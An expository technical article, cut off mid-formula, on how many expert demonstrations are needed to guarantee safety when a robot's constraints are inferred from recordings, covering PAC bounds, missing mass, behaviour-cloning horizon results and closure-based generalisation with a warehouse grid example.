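# How many demonstrations make a policy safe when its constraints were inferred from them

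## What a safety guarantee for inferred constraints states

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert at work to infer the rules the expert followed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, and an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) learns to collect as much of it as possible. The reward is often easy to specify, as in "reach the goal quickly". The things to avoid along the way are harder to list because there are many of them, they depend on circumstances, and people avoid most of them without writing them down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cars merging on a highway, where the gap between them can shrink in slow, dense traffic but must grow in bad weather. Few drivers could state that rule as a formula, but recordings of their driving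 show it. An agent that infers the rule can follow it while planning its own route for its own task.

A rule inferred from a finite number of recordings can be wrong, and an agent that acts on a wrong rule may do the harm that the correct rule exists to prevent. The number of recordings needed to make the agent's behaviour safe ranges from one to a great many. That number, and how sure anyone can be that the behaviour is safe, depend on what "safe" means and on what the designer is willing to assume about the expert and the rule.

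### A robot on a grid

For example, a robot on a warehouse floor of 10 × 10 cells starts in the bottom-left cell and has 20 steps to reach the top-right cell. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits, and its moves always succeed. The shortest route takes 18 moves. Twelve cells in the middle (columns 4 to 7, rows 4 to 6) are off limits because people work there. The robot's only information about this restriction is a set of recordings in which a human operator, who knows about it, drives the same machine from start to goal.

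The standard model for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states (the cells), actions (the moves), the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state-action pair, a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 for each pair, and a limit ξ on total cost. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Running it for one episode of H steps produces a trajectory, and averaging over trajectories gives the policy's expected total cost:

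J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later costs count for less. The agent seeks the highest expected reward among policies with J(π) ≤ ξ. If there are several constraints, each has its own cost and limit. On the warehouse floor, a step that ends in a forbidden cell costs 1 and every other step costs 0.

Setting ξ = 0 gives a hard constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so their expected total is zero only if the forbidden pairs never occur. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) writes the same requirement as a condition that holds with probability 1 at every time step. With ξ > 0, the constraint is cumulative and allows some violations. If ξ = 0.1 and γ = 1, a policy can meet the limit by entering one forbidden cell in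 every tenth episode, or by parking among the workers for ten steps once in a hundred episodes. That may be acceptable if the cost represents wear on the wheels, but it clearly isn't here, so the warehouse rule is a hard constraint.

The distinction between the two kinds is less clear in software. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) poses its problem with a limit of zero, but the neural network trained to recognise forbidden pairs never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Every action therefore has a small estimated cost and no policy could meet the limit, so the implementation uses a very small positive limit instead.

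The notation from here on is this:

| Symbol | Meaning | On the warehouse floor |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of demonstrations, each one recorded run of the expert | runs by the operator |
| H | steps in an episode | 20 |
| c, ξ | cost, and the limit on its expected total | 1 per step ending in a forbidden cell; ξ = 0 |
| F | the true safe set | 88 cells |
| F̂ | the inferred safe set | what the learner takes F to be |
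| ε | tolerated error | for example, 5% of episodes |
| δ | tolerated probability that the sample was unlucky | for example, 1% |

The letters differ from paper to paper. Liu and colleagues, for instance, write ε for the cost limit.

### Two ways to be wrong

An inferred safe set F̂ can wrongly allow a cell that is outside F, where somebody may get hurt. It can also wrongly forbid a cell that is in F, so that the robot has to take a longer route or cannot do a job.

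Suppose the operator has made one run, along the bottom row and up the right-hand column, which covers 19 cells. One learner could set F̂ to exactly those 19 cells, which wrongly forbids 69 cells and wrongly allows none. Another learner could look for the smallest rule that explains the run. No run can be shorter, so the smallest rule forbids nothing, and F̂ is the whole floor, with twelve cells wrongly allowed and none wrongly forbidden. Of the 48,620 shortest routes from corner to corner, 43,512 cross the block, so a robot that picked one at random would break the real rule in 89% of its episodes.

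Both rules fit the recording perfectly. Liu and colleagues call the inference problem ill-posed because different constraints explain the same demonstrations equally well, so we cannot identify the true one from the data alone.

Much of the later work builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Scobee and Sastry chose between such rules by likelihood. They assumed that the reward is known and that the expert picks among the permitted trajectories with a probability that grows exponentially with their reward. Forbidding high-reward trajectories that never occur in the data raises the probability of those that do, so without a limit, the most likely rule forbids every state-action pair missing from the data. Scobee and Sastry therefore added one prohibition at a time and stopped when the improvement fell below a threshold.

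On the 9 × 9 test grid, the share of false prohibitions fell as the number of demonstrations rose, but fewer than ten demonstrations combined with a very low threshold produced many false ones. Even with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a forbidden action, the diagonal move up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever use that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence that it was forbidden. The omission is harmless for that task but would matter for a robot heading the other way. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method found only some of the obstacle's cells and inferred three prohibitions that did not exist.

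These measurements do not bound either error. Scobee and Sastry prove that the greedy search rules out at least 63% of the probability mass that the best set of equally many prohibitions would rule out, but this guarantee does not involve the number of demonstrations, N. Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states and unknown dynamics, with a penalty that favours the fewest prohibitions, and validated it by experiment. In 2024 Liu and colleagues still listed theoretical grounding among the field's long-term open questions, since most existing theory dealt with inferring rewards. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) derives sample-size bounds, but they apply to data that a learner gathers by exploring its environment, not to recordings of an expert. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that methods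 of this family have few theoretical guarantees on how accurately they recover the constraint.

### Probably approximately correct

The usual form for a guarantee that does have N in it is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Let D be the set of N demonstrations, π̂ the policy that the learner plans from D, and risk(π̂) the probability that π̂ enters a forbidden cell during one episode. A PAC guarantee is a statement of the form

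P( risk(π̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever N is at least some number that depends on ε, δ and the problem.

The outer probability P is over the demonstrations, while the inner risk is over future episodes of one fixed policy. Suppose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and 1,000 warehouses with the same floor, the same forbidden block and operators with the same habits each record their own N demonstrations. In about 990 or more of them, the resulting robot breaks the rule in at most 5% of its episodes. In the other ten or so, the demonstrations were unrepresentative, and the guarantee puts no limit on how often the robot breaks the rule. A manager can't tell from the guarantee which group her warehouse is in. Before anyone has looked at the demonstrations, the chance that the robot's next episode breaks the rule is at most (1 − δ)ε + δ, just under 6%.

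The forbidden block is fixed but unknown, not random, and the 1 − δ guarantee must hold whichever candidate rule is true.

Sometimes δ has to cover random sampling in the algorithm as well as randomness in the data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its cost function but not how its environment responds to its actions. The analysis relies on the noisy observations confining the true dynamics to a stated band, and on at least one of a finite number of randomly sampled models lying close to the truth. Each condition has its own failure probability, and a guarantee that relies on both must add the two. The resulting bound applies to the policy's expected total cost, so a single episode may still exceed the limit.

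### What has to be in the statement

A safety guarantee for the warehouse means little if it omits any of its assumptions, its confidence level, or its limit on violations. A complete one might read as follows. If the operator never enters a forbidden cell, if the N runs are independent samples of how that operator drives this floor, and if the forbidden cells form one rectangle, then with probability at least 0.99 over the runs, the planned policy enters a forbidden cell in at most 5% of its episodes.

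What a guarantee states depends first on the quantity ε bounds. This can be the chance that a single state is mislabelled, the chance of a violation anywhere in a trajectory, or the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds ξ. It can also be unrelated to safety. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses ε to bound lost reward, in a setting where the learner is given the constraints in advance. It gives a PAC guarantee that, with enough expert trajectories of sufficient length, the learner recovers, with high probability, behaviour within ε of the best.

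The guarantee also depends on the distribution under which ε is measured. The rule that forbids nothing has zero error on the operator's routes, because the operator visits only allowed cells. On randomly chosen shortest routes, the same rule fails in 89% of episodes. A small error on the expert's distribution therefore protects the robot only to the extent that it goes where the expert went, and a robot that plans its own routes may go elsewhere.

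The weakest useful assumption about the demonstrator is that they never break the rule. Scobee and Sastry note that one violating demonstration is enough to keep their procedure from learning the constraint it violates. A stronger assumption is that the demonstrator also pursues a known reward well, so every shortcut they decline is evidence of a constraint. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) need only safe demonstrations for their safety result. They also assume optimality to show that the learner's performance eventually matches that of the best safe policy.

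The last piece is the class of rules that the designer considers possible. After the operator's one run, 81 cells remain unseen. If any set of cells may be forbidden, 2⁸¹ rules (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) fit the recording. If the forbidden cells form a rectangle, that number falls to 2,025, plus the empty rule. The smaller class still proves no new cell safe, because a single cell is a rectangle and any of the 81 might be the forbidden one. If the designer instead assumes that the *allowed* cells form a rectangle, the same run along two edges of the floor proves the whole floor safe, since the only rectangle that contains the run is the floor itself. In this warehouse that assumption is false, and the proof would allow the robot to drive through the block. The closure of the safe examples is the set of points allowed by every rule in the class that fits the recordings. It is guaranteed to be safe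 only if the true rule is in the class. Proving anything safe beyond what the recordings show requires some assumption of this kind. Vignola and colleagues make the same point about unknown dynamics, where nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions.

### From one step to a whole episode

A small risk per step is a much larger risk per episode. If the chance of a violation at each step, given none so far, is ε, then the chance of a clean episode is (1 − ε)^H and the episode's risk is 1 − (1 − ε)^H. For H = 20:

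| Risk per step | Risk per episode |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 64.2% |
| 10% | 87.8% |

So a learner that is 99% safe per step drives among the workers in nearly one episode out of five. To keep the episode risk below 5%, the per-step risk must stay below about 0.26%, or one step in 390.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step whatever happened before, which is rarely true of real errors. Suppose the only known fact is that 1% of robots are in a forbidden cell at each of the 20 steps. The episode risk is 1% if they are the same robots at every step, and 20% if no robot is in a forbidden cell more than once. The higher figure, H (the number of steps) times ε (the risk per step), is an upper bound under any pattern of dependence, so it is the safe one to use when it is not known how the errors cluster.

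An expected total cost can also bound the probability of a violation. With a cost of 1 per violating step and no discounting, J(π) is the expected number of violating steps, and the probability of at least one violation is no greater than J(π). Discounting loosens this bound. With γ = 0.95, a violation on the last of 20 steps adds only 0.38 to the total, so a policy with J(π) = 0.05 may break the rule in as many as 13% of its episodes.

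### Data for safety and data for usefulness

Two planners can start from the operator's single run. The first drives only through cells that appear in the recording. It is safe with N = 1, with no ε or δ in the guarantee, because the operator entered all of those cells and does not break the rule. But the robot can do little except repeat the operator's route, and it cannot reach a job in column 2, row 8 until somebody records a way there. A second run, up the left side and along the top, raises the number of proven cells from 19 to 36, and further runs bring it towards 88. More data reduce the number of wrongly forbidden cells, and no cell is ever wrongly allowed.

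The second planner acts on its best estimate of the rule. After one run, that estimate may well be that nothing is forbidden, which leads to the 89% failure rate. More runs help. If there were no rule and the operator chose among shortest routes at random, one run would miss the block with probability 0.105, but three runs would all miss it with probability about 0.001. A learner that takes these probabilities into account will start to forbid cells in the middle of the floor after a handful of runs, so with this planner, whether people get hurt depends on N.

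Most methods in the literature belong with one planner or the other, though which one is not always obvious. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as guaranteed safe only when every parameter value consistent with the demonstrations marks it safe. A planner confined to such states is of the first kind, if the class of constraints is correct. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) also derives guaranteed *unsafe* states, and the estimated unsafe set lies inside the true one if the true one is thick enough. A planner that avoided only those states would be of the second kind, since unsafe states can remain outside the estimate. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats demonstrated state-action pairs as known to be safe, but it trains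 the agent to value them more highly without prohibiting the rest. The agent can therefore leave the proven set, and safety at N = 1 is then no longer assured.

The same method can give either kind of guarantee, depending on what it observes exactly. Lindner and colleagues consider cumulative constraints, under which any mixture of safe policies is itself safe, so the expert's demonstrated policies, however few, yield a convex safe set. This holds as long as the learner knows each policy's long-run averages exactly. In practice it must estimate them from recorded trajectories. A recording shows whether the operator entered a cell, but no finite number of recordings determines an average exactly, so the guarantee becomes a PAC one. With at least a minimum number of trajectories per policy, the excess cost is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

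*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to give an estimate-based learner some of the first planner's behaviour. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With few demonstrations the constraint is very strict and the policy poor, and more demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. Too little data should then reduce performance instead of safety. However, the confidence is a quantile of a probability distribution that a neural network produces, so it is only as good as that network's fit. The natural way to check it is to test on runs held out from the learning.

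The first planner also has a weakness, because it relies on the operator never breaking the rule, and this becomes less likely with each added recording. If one run in a hundred cuts a corner of the block, a single recording breaks the rule with probability 0.01, but a collection of 100 contains at least one violation with probability 0.63. The planner will treat every cell on any such run as proven safe.

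## Counting demonstrations when each state must be seen

In the warehouse, a robot that drives only through recorded cells is safe after a single run. In any environment, this kind of planner allows an action in a state only if a demonstration contains that action in that state. It doesn't generalise, so a recorded move up from one cell is not evidence that the same move is safe from the cell beside it. The counts below assume that the operator never breaks the rule and that the rule stays the same from step to step.

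Safety after one demonstration depends on moves always succeeding, because a recorded action then leads to the same permitted cell every time. The last cell of a demonstration could be a dead end, but the warehouse operator reaches the goal after 18 moves and waits there for the remaining two steps, so the robot can wait there too. If two demonstrations cross at one cell, the robot can start on one and finish on the other, so the two give four routes.

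### When a move can end somewhere else

With random transitions, a recorded action can take the robot to a state that no recording contains. Suppose the floor is wet in column 10, row 5, and a robot that tries to move up from there sometimes slides left into column 9, row 5. The operator's one run, along the bottom and up the right-hand side, went through without sliding. The robot copies the run, slides, and has no recorded action for the cell where it now stands. The cell itself is safe, because an operator who breaks the rule with probability zero would not make a move that could end in a forbidden cell. But the robot must now choose an action without evidence, and that action may be the violation. (If the operator was merely lucky, and the recorded runs just happen to contain no violation, even the cell it slid into could be forbidden.)

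A planner with a list of the states that each action can lead to can rule out such moves in advance, by pruning:

1. Allow every state-action pair in the recordings.
2. Remove each pair that has a known successor with no allowed action left.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

The remaining pairs form the largest subset of the recorded pairs that the robot never has to leave, assuming the list of successors is complete. If no actions remain at the starting state, the recordings don't support any plan and the robot should stay parked.

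In the wet-floor example, the move up from column 10, row 5 is removed first. The robot then has no permitted action in that cell, so the move into it is removed next. This continues down the column and back along the bottom row until all 14 cells from the start to the wet patch are removed. One more recording that passes through column 9, row 5 on its way to the goal restores them all.

Pruning does very little if the list of successors comes only from the recordings. Every state in the middle of a recording has a recorded action, so pruning removes only dead ends where recordings stop. It becomes useful when an engineer supplies the list from a simulator, slip tests or the logs of other robots. If that list is complete, the pruned plan carries no risk at any N, but the list may be missing successors that nobody has observed.

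The number of times n(s, a) that the data contain an action bounds this remaining risk. A set of successors with total probability q escapes n observations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). If an action has at most k possible successors, there are at most 2ᵏ such sets. The bound must also hold for all |S||A| state-action pairs at once, and for any value of n up to NH, since n depends on the data. Adding up these chances of failure and setting the total to δ gives

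q(s, a) ≤ [ k ln 2 + ln(|S||A|NH/δ) ] / n(s, a).

The risk of meeting an unobserved successor during an episode is at most the sum of these terms over its steps. With 100 states, 5 actions, 3 successors per action, 10,000 demonstrations of 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 23.5. Keeping the episode risk below 5% then requires about 9,400 observations of each action the robot uses. A planner can penalize actions by this bound so that it prefers routes operators have used often. Knowing a minimum probability for slides helps even more. If every possible slide happens at least 1% of the time, about 1,030 observations of each action reveal all successors with probability 95%, and the pruned plan then has no remaining risk.

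### Seeing every state once

Even without a list of successors, the robot is safe if the demonstrations cover every state that the operator can reach and must act in. Each recorded action then leads only to states that also have a recorded action, so the allowed set is closed without pruning.

Suppose each of these states turns up in a demonstration with probability at least p. The chance that N independent demonstrations all miss a given state is at most (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN). The chance that they miss at least one of |S| states is at most |S|e^(−pN), and this is no more than δ when

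N ≥ ln(|S|/δ) / p.

For 100 states, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 760 demonstrations. A 20 × 20 floor has 400 states, and if the minimum visit probability falls proportionally, to p = 0.0025, the count rises to about 3,600. Almost all of this growth comes from p. The number of states and the confidence level enter only through the logarithm, so tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.01 in the smaller example adds only about 160 demonstrations.

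The episode length limits p. A run of 20 steps visits at most 20 different states, so 100 states cannot all have a visit probability above 0.2. At that limit, 38 demonstrations would be enough. Real operators fall far below it because they repeat their favourite routes, and the states that matter for safety tend to be the ones they visit least. The designer must also get p from a source other than the recordings, because they can miss rare states entirely. A state that the operator enters in one run out of 500 has a 37% chance of being absent from 500 recordings, and in that case nothing in them shows that it exists.

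### Missing mass

If some states are extremely rare, no realistic number of demonstrations will cover every state. It may be enough that a new demonstration is unlikely to visit any state that the earlier ones missed. The probability that it does is called the missing mass.

If the operator visits a state in a fraction v of runs, the chance that N runs miss it and the next run visits it is v(1 − v)ᴺ. This is small for common states, which the N runs have probably visited, and for very rare ones, which the next run will probably miss too. The product is largest at v = 1/(N + 1), where it is below 4/(9N). Summing over states bounds the expected missing mass by 4|S|/(9N), with no assumption about p. For 100 states, about 890 demonstrations bring this bound down to 5%.

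This also holds for the robot if the operator always takes the same action in the same cell. The robot copies that action wherever a recording has one, so it drives exactly as the operator would until it reaches an unseen state. It is therefore exactly as likely as the operator to reach one.

Many operators do not always act the same way in the same state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lets the expert's choice depend on the time step as well as the state, so a visit to a state at step 3 doesn't show what the expert would do there at step 7. Each of the H steps then has its own missing mass. The paper shows that after N demonstrations, a new one spends on average at most 4|S|H/(9N) steps in states not yet seen at that step. For 100 states and 20 steps, lowering this bound to 0.05 steps takes about 17,800 demonstrations.

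That figure is an average over lucky and unlucky data sets. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, which adds 3√|S| ln(H/δ)/N per step. With δ = 0.05, the count rises to about 90,000.

Both counts are proportional to the number of states, and each additional thing a state has to describe multiplies that number. If a second vehicle can be in any of the 100 cells, there are 10,000 states, and the 17,800 demonstrations become about 1.8 million.

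### From unseen states to violations

Imitation learning theory measures a learner by the expected reward it loses relative to the expert. This becomes a measure of safety if each step earns a reward of 1 when it obeys the rule and 0 when it violates it. An expert who never violates the rule collects the maximum reward, so the learner's loss equals its expected number of violating steps. The learner doesn't need to know the rule, because the theorems hold for every reward function with values between 0 and 1.

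The standard method is behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded action in states that have one and acts arbitrarily in the others. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at most of order |S|H²/N when the expert is deterministic. One factor of H comes from counting states separately at each step. The other arises because the robot can spend the rest of the episode among the workers after a wrong guess. With the constant 4/9 from the missing-mass bound, keeping the expected number of violating steps below 0.05 on the 100-cell floor takes about 356,000 demonstrations.

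No algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in every environment. The proof uses a world with one bad state, one common state and |S| − 2 rare states. Each rare state comes up with probability 1/(N + 1) at a given step, which maximizes the chance that the state is missing from the data and then turns up. The expert's action earns a reward and leads to a freshly drawn state. Any other action sends the learner to the bad state permanently. The expert never enters the bad state, so that state can represent the forbidden cells, and the loss counts the steps that end there.

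In that world, every action except the expert's is harmful, including doing nothing. By contrast, a warehouse robot that can brake safely anywhere can stop when it reaches an unseen state, so too little data leads to unfinished jobs rather than violations. A car at speed or an aircraft has no such action, so once transitions are random, even a planner that never generalises needs data for safety as well as for finishing jobs.

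### Knowing the transitions, or asking the expert

Rajaraman and colleagues also consider a learner that knows all transition probabilities. Their algorithm copies the expert on the states in one half of the data. For the remaining states, it chooses actions that make the robot's visit frequencies match those in the other half. The bound falls to |S|H^(3/2)/N, because a robot that knows the transitions can recover from a mistake. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove that the exponent 3/2 on H is the best possible with three or more states.

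The better rate lowers the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires only when episodes are longer than 144 steps, because its constant in the proofs is 16/3 instead of 4/9. Worst-case constants are rarely tight, so the algorithm may need fewer demonstrations than the guarantee requires. But a robot that knows where each action leads still needs to know which actions are forbidden, and if it starts in an unseen state, it can choose wrongly at every step.

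An expert who never violates the rule is optimal when the reward is minus the number of violations. This optimality doesn't help when transitions are unknown, because the |S|H²/N lower bound holds even for optimal experts, but it can help when transitions are known. For environments with three states and a reward only at the last step, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss to about 1/N with no dependence on H, a rate that no algorithm reaches for arbitrary experts. They leave open whether the same is possible with many states.

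In the worst case, a learner that can drive around and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches doesn't need far less data than one that only watches demonstrations. In the world with the bad state, a learner that departs from the expert's advice ends up where there is nothing left to learn, so it learns most by following the advice throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. On a real floor, a half-trained robot that learns this way may also commit violations in the process.

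Asking the expert questions helps under more favourable conditions. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures the expert's effort by questions answered instead of runs recorded, and proves that, by this measure, a learner that asks questions outperforms behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can ask a number of questions that doesn't depend on the number of states, provided it can represent the expert's value function (here, how many violations to expect after each action if the expert then takes over). Under that assumption alone, any method that works from recordings needs a number of them that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies.

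### What changed about the horizon

Until 2024, the factor H² was widely taken as the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it comes from two separate assumptions. Let Π be the set of policies that the expert might be following and R the largest total reward in an episode. If the expert is deterministic and behaviour cloning minimises the logarithmic loss (it picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable), then with probability at least 1 − δ it loses at most

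8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / N.

H does not appear in the formula, but R and Π can depend on it. R = H if we count violating steps, and R = 1 if we count only whether an episode contains a violation. The term ln|Π| equals |S| ln|A| if the expert's action depends only on the state, and H|S| ln|A| if it can also depend on the time step.

The proof uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert at some point in an episode. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Older analyses added up errors step by step, which made their bounds looser by a factor of H.

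The missing-mass argument gives the same pattern. For a deterministic operator on the 100-cell floor, with 20 steps and a bound of 0.05, the counts are:

| Bound on | Action depends on the cell only | Action also depends on the time step |
|---|---|---|
| probability of any violation | \|S\|/N: 890 | \|S\|H/N: 17,800 |
| expected violating steps | \|S\|H/N: 17,800 | \|S\|H²/N: 356,000 |

So the difference between 890 and 356,000 demonstrations comes from the operator's regularity and the definition of harm. The general formula requires more demonstrations than these direct counts. With five actions and δ = 0.05, it requires about 26,300 in the case that needs the fewest. However, it holds with 95% confidence, whereas the table gives averages. The remaining factor H in the lower left cannot be removed in general. Foster and colleagues construct an example with two states, two actions and two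 candidate policies in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times H/N, even if it can query the expert.

Imitation generally takes more demonstrations when the expert chooses partly at random. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists known lower bounds of H/ε demonstrations for deterministic experts and 1/ε² for random ones. Violations are an exception because the slow term in the bound for random experts is proportional to how much the expected future reward varies between the actions the expert picks. If none of those actions ever leads to a violation, they are equally good and the term is zero. Imitating an operator who passes the block sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right therefore takes little extra data.

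Learning from operators who make mistakes takes far more demonstrations. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the learner has to match the expert without the noise. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of steps H as (1 − η)^(−(H+2)). With η = 5%, this factor is about 3 for 20 steps, 187 for 100 steps and more than 30,000 for 200 steps. A learner that can ask the noisy expert about the states it reaches needs only a number polynomial in H. These results hold even if the learner knows the noise level and the kind of noise.

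*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids the need for demonstrations from every state in another way, by fitting a reward that is linear in a fixed set of features. The learned policy approaches the expert's at a rate of 1/N. However, the policies give every action some positive probability, including the forbidden ones, so they can come close to satisfying a hard constraint but never satisfy it exactly.

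### Estimating the missing mass from the recordings

All these counts assume the worst-case distribution of visits. Once the demonstrations have been recorded, the Good–Turing method can estimate how many new states the next one would contain. The estimate is the number of states that appear in exactly one demonstration, divided by N.

The Good–Turing estimate works because it averages how many new states each demonstration would have added if it had come last. Those are the states that appear in none of the other demonstrations, so counting them for every demonstration counts each state that appears in exactly one. Strictly, the average describes a collection of N − 1 demonstrations, but this makes no practical difference.

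Suppose 500 recordings contain 12 states that appear in only one recording each, and these 12 are spread over 9 recordings. The expected number of new states in the next run is about 12/500, or 0.024, and the chance that it contains any is about 9/500, or 1.8%. The worst-case bound for 100 states and 500 demonstrations is 8.9%, so this operator is more predictable than the worst case. If the operator's habits change during the episode, the same cell must count as a different state at each step.

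The estimate is rough when the counts are small, and the missing mass can be above zero even when no state appears exactly once. The estimate also depends on the recordings being independent runs of the same operator on the same floor. If each run appears in the data twice, no state appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however much is missing.

### When the robot has a different goal

Some of these results hold for any plan made of allowed actions, and others only for a robot that imitates the operator. Pruning with a complete list of successors protects every plan made of allowed actions. So does full coverage of the reachable states, because allowed actions then cannot take the robot out of the allowed set. The risk bound based on n(s, a) also holds for these plans, because an action's effects don't depend on why the robot chose it.

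The missing-mass counts, the |S|H²/N bound, the horizon results and the Good–Turing estimate apply only to imitation, because they weight each state by how often the operator visits it. Suppose the operator turns into a side aisle in one run out of 1,000, and hardly any of the aisle's states are in the data. The aisle adds at most 0.1% to an imitator's risk. A robot whose new job is in that aisle goes there in every episode, so its risk from the aisle can be up to 1,000 times as high.

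Recording separate demonstrations for each task restores the imitation guarantee but requires many more demonstrations. *World Action Planner* (2026) considers experts whose policies differ from task to task, so K demonstrations spread over |C| tasks leave only K/|C| for each, and the lower bound applies to each task separately. Ten tasks at 17,800 demonstrations each would require 178,000. Evidence about safety is easier to share because an action permitted on one task is permitted on the others, so the counts n(s, a) can pool the recordings from all ten.

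A policy that is safe on a new job may still be unable to do it. One visit per state may leave the robot only one allowed action in each, which is enough to keep it safe but not to let it go anywhere new. The coverage formula also works for state-action pairs, so covering 400 permitted pairs that each occur in at least 0.25% of runs takes about 3,600 demonstrations. But an operator on a shortest route to the top-right corner never moves left or down, so p is zero for those moves, and no number of such runs will let the robot drive back.

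## Generalising from safe examples with a restricted class of constraints

A planner that treats every state-action pair separately can't send the robot home, because the operator never drove left. But the warehouse rule only forbids certain cells, so a cell that is safe to enter from the left is also safe to enter from the right. Once the designer assumes this, the robot can drive back along the operator's route without any extra demonstrations. The assumption shrinks the class of possible constraints from arbitrary sets of state-action pairs to arbitrary sets of cells. Even smaller classes also let the learner infer whether cells that appear in no recording are safe.

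### The closure

Let 𝒞 be the class of safe sets that the designer considers possible, and S the set of states in the demonstrations. The closure of S is the intersection of all members of 𝒞 that contain S:

closure(S) = ⋂ { G ∈ 𝒞 : S ⊆ G }.

If the true safe set F belongs to 𝒞 and the expert never left it, the closure contains only safe states. The proof takes two lines:

1. F is in 𝒞 and contains S, so F is one of the sets in the intersection.
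2. An intersection lies inside each of its members, so closure(S) ⊆ F.

This argument doesn't depend on N or on any probability distribution, so a planner that keeps the robot inside the closure is safe after any number of demonstrations, including one, even on tasks other than the operator's. If an action can have more than one outcome, the planner also needs a complete list of successors so that it can prune actions that might lead out of the closure. The proof holds only if F is in 𝒞.

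*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the closure as the largest set of states allowed by every candidate rule that fits the recordings. At least one of these rules forbids any given state outside the closure, so a learner that allows such a state may be allowing an unsafe one. But a learner that stays inside the closure may be safe and useless, because the closure can contain little beyond the recorded states. How fast the closure grows with N depends on the class of constraints.

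### A box of safe operating conditions

Suppose a machine is safe as long as its temperature and pressure each stay within a fixed but unknown range. The safe set is then a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or a d-dimensional box if there are d measured quantities. The closure of the recorded readings is the smallest such box that contains them. Two safe readings, 20 °C at 5 bar and 80 °C at 1 bar, are enough to prove that 50 °C at 3 bar is safe.

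To work out how much data is needed, we assume for now that the N readings are independent draws from the conditions under which the operator normally runs the machine.

1. From each of the 2d faces of the true box, grow a slab inwards until a reading falls in it with probability ε/(2d).
2. If every slab contains a recorded reading, the closure reaches into all of them. Whatever it leaves out lies within the slabs and has a total probability of at most ε.
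3. All N readings miss a given slab with probability (1 − ε/2d)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN/2d).
4. Adding this up over the 2d slabs, the chance that any slab stays empty is at most 2d·e^(−εN/2d). This is no more than δ when

N ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 351 readings for d = 2 and about 2,400 for d = 10. Here ε bounds only the share of normal conditions that are wrongly forbidden, in which the machine would not run. No unsafe condition is allowed, whatever the value of N.

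Learning a constraint from a restricted class takes far fewer demonstrations than counting state by state. Ten quantities with ten possible values each make ten billion states, for which the missing-mass bound requires about 89 billion demonstrations.

### Whole runs as samples

Readings from the same run are not independent. A run of 20 steps gives 20 readings, so 351 readings could come from only 18 runs. If conditions hardly change during a run, the 351 readings contain little more information than 18 readings, one from each run.

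The solution is to count each run as one sample. A box depends only on the lowest and highest value of each quantity in a run. The slab argument still works if each slab grows until a *run* enters it with probability ε/(2d). So 351 runs of any length ensure, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of new runs leave the closure at any step. If the learner instead took one random reading from each run and multiplied the risk per step by 20, it would need about 7,000 runs for the same guarantee.

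Control engineers know this way of counting as the scenario approach. A designer chooses k numbers at the lowest cost that satisfies all N observed scenarios. In this case a scenario is a run, the k = 2d numbers are the limits of the box, and the cost is the sum of its side lengths. If the problem is convex and the scenarios are independent, the chance that more than a fraction ε of future scenarios violate the design is at most

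Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to k − 1.

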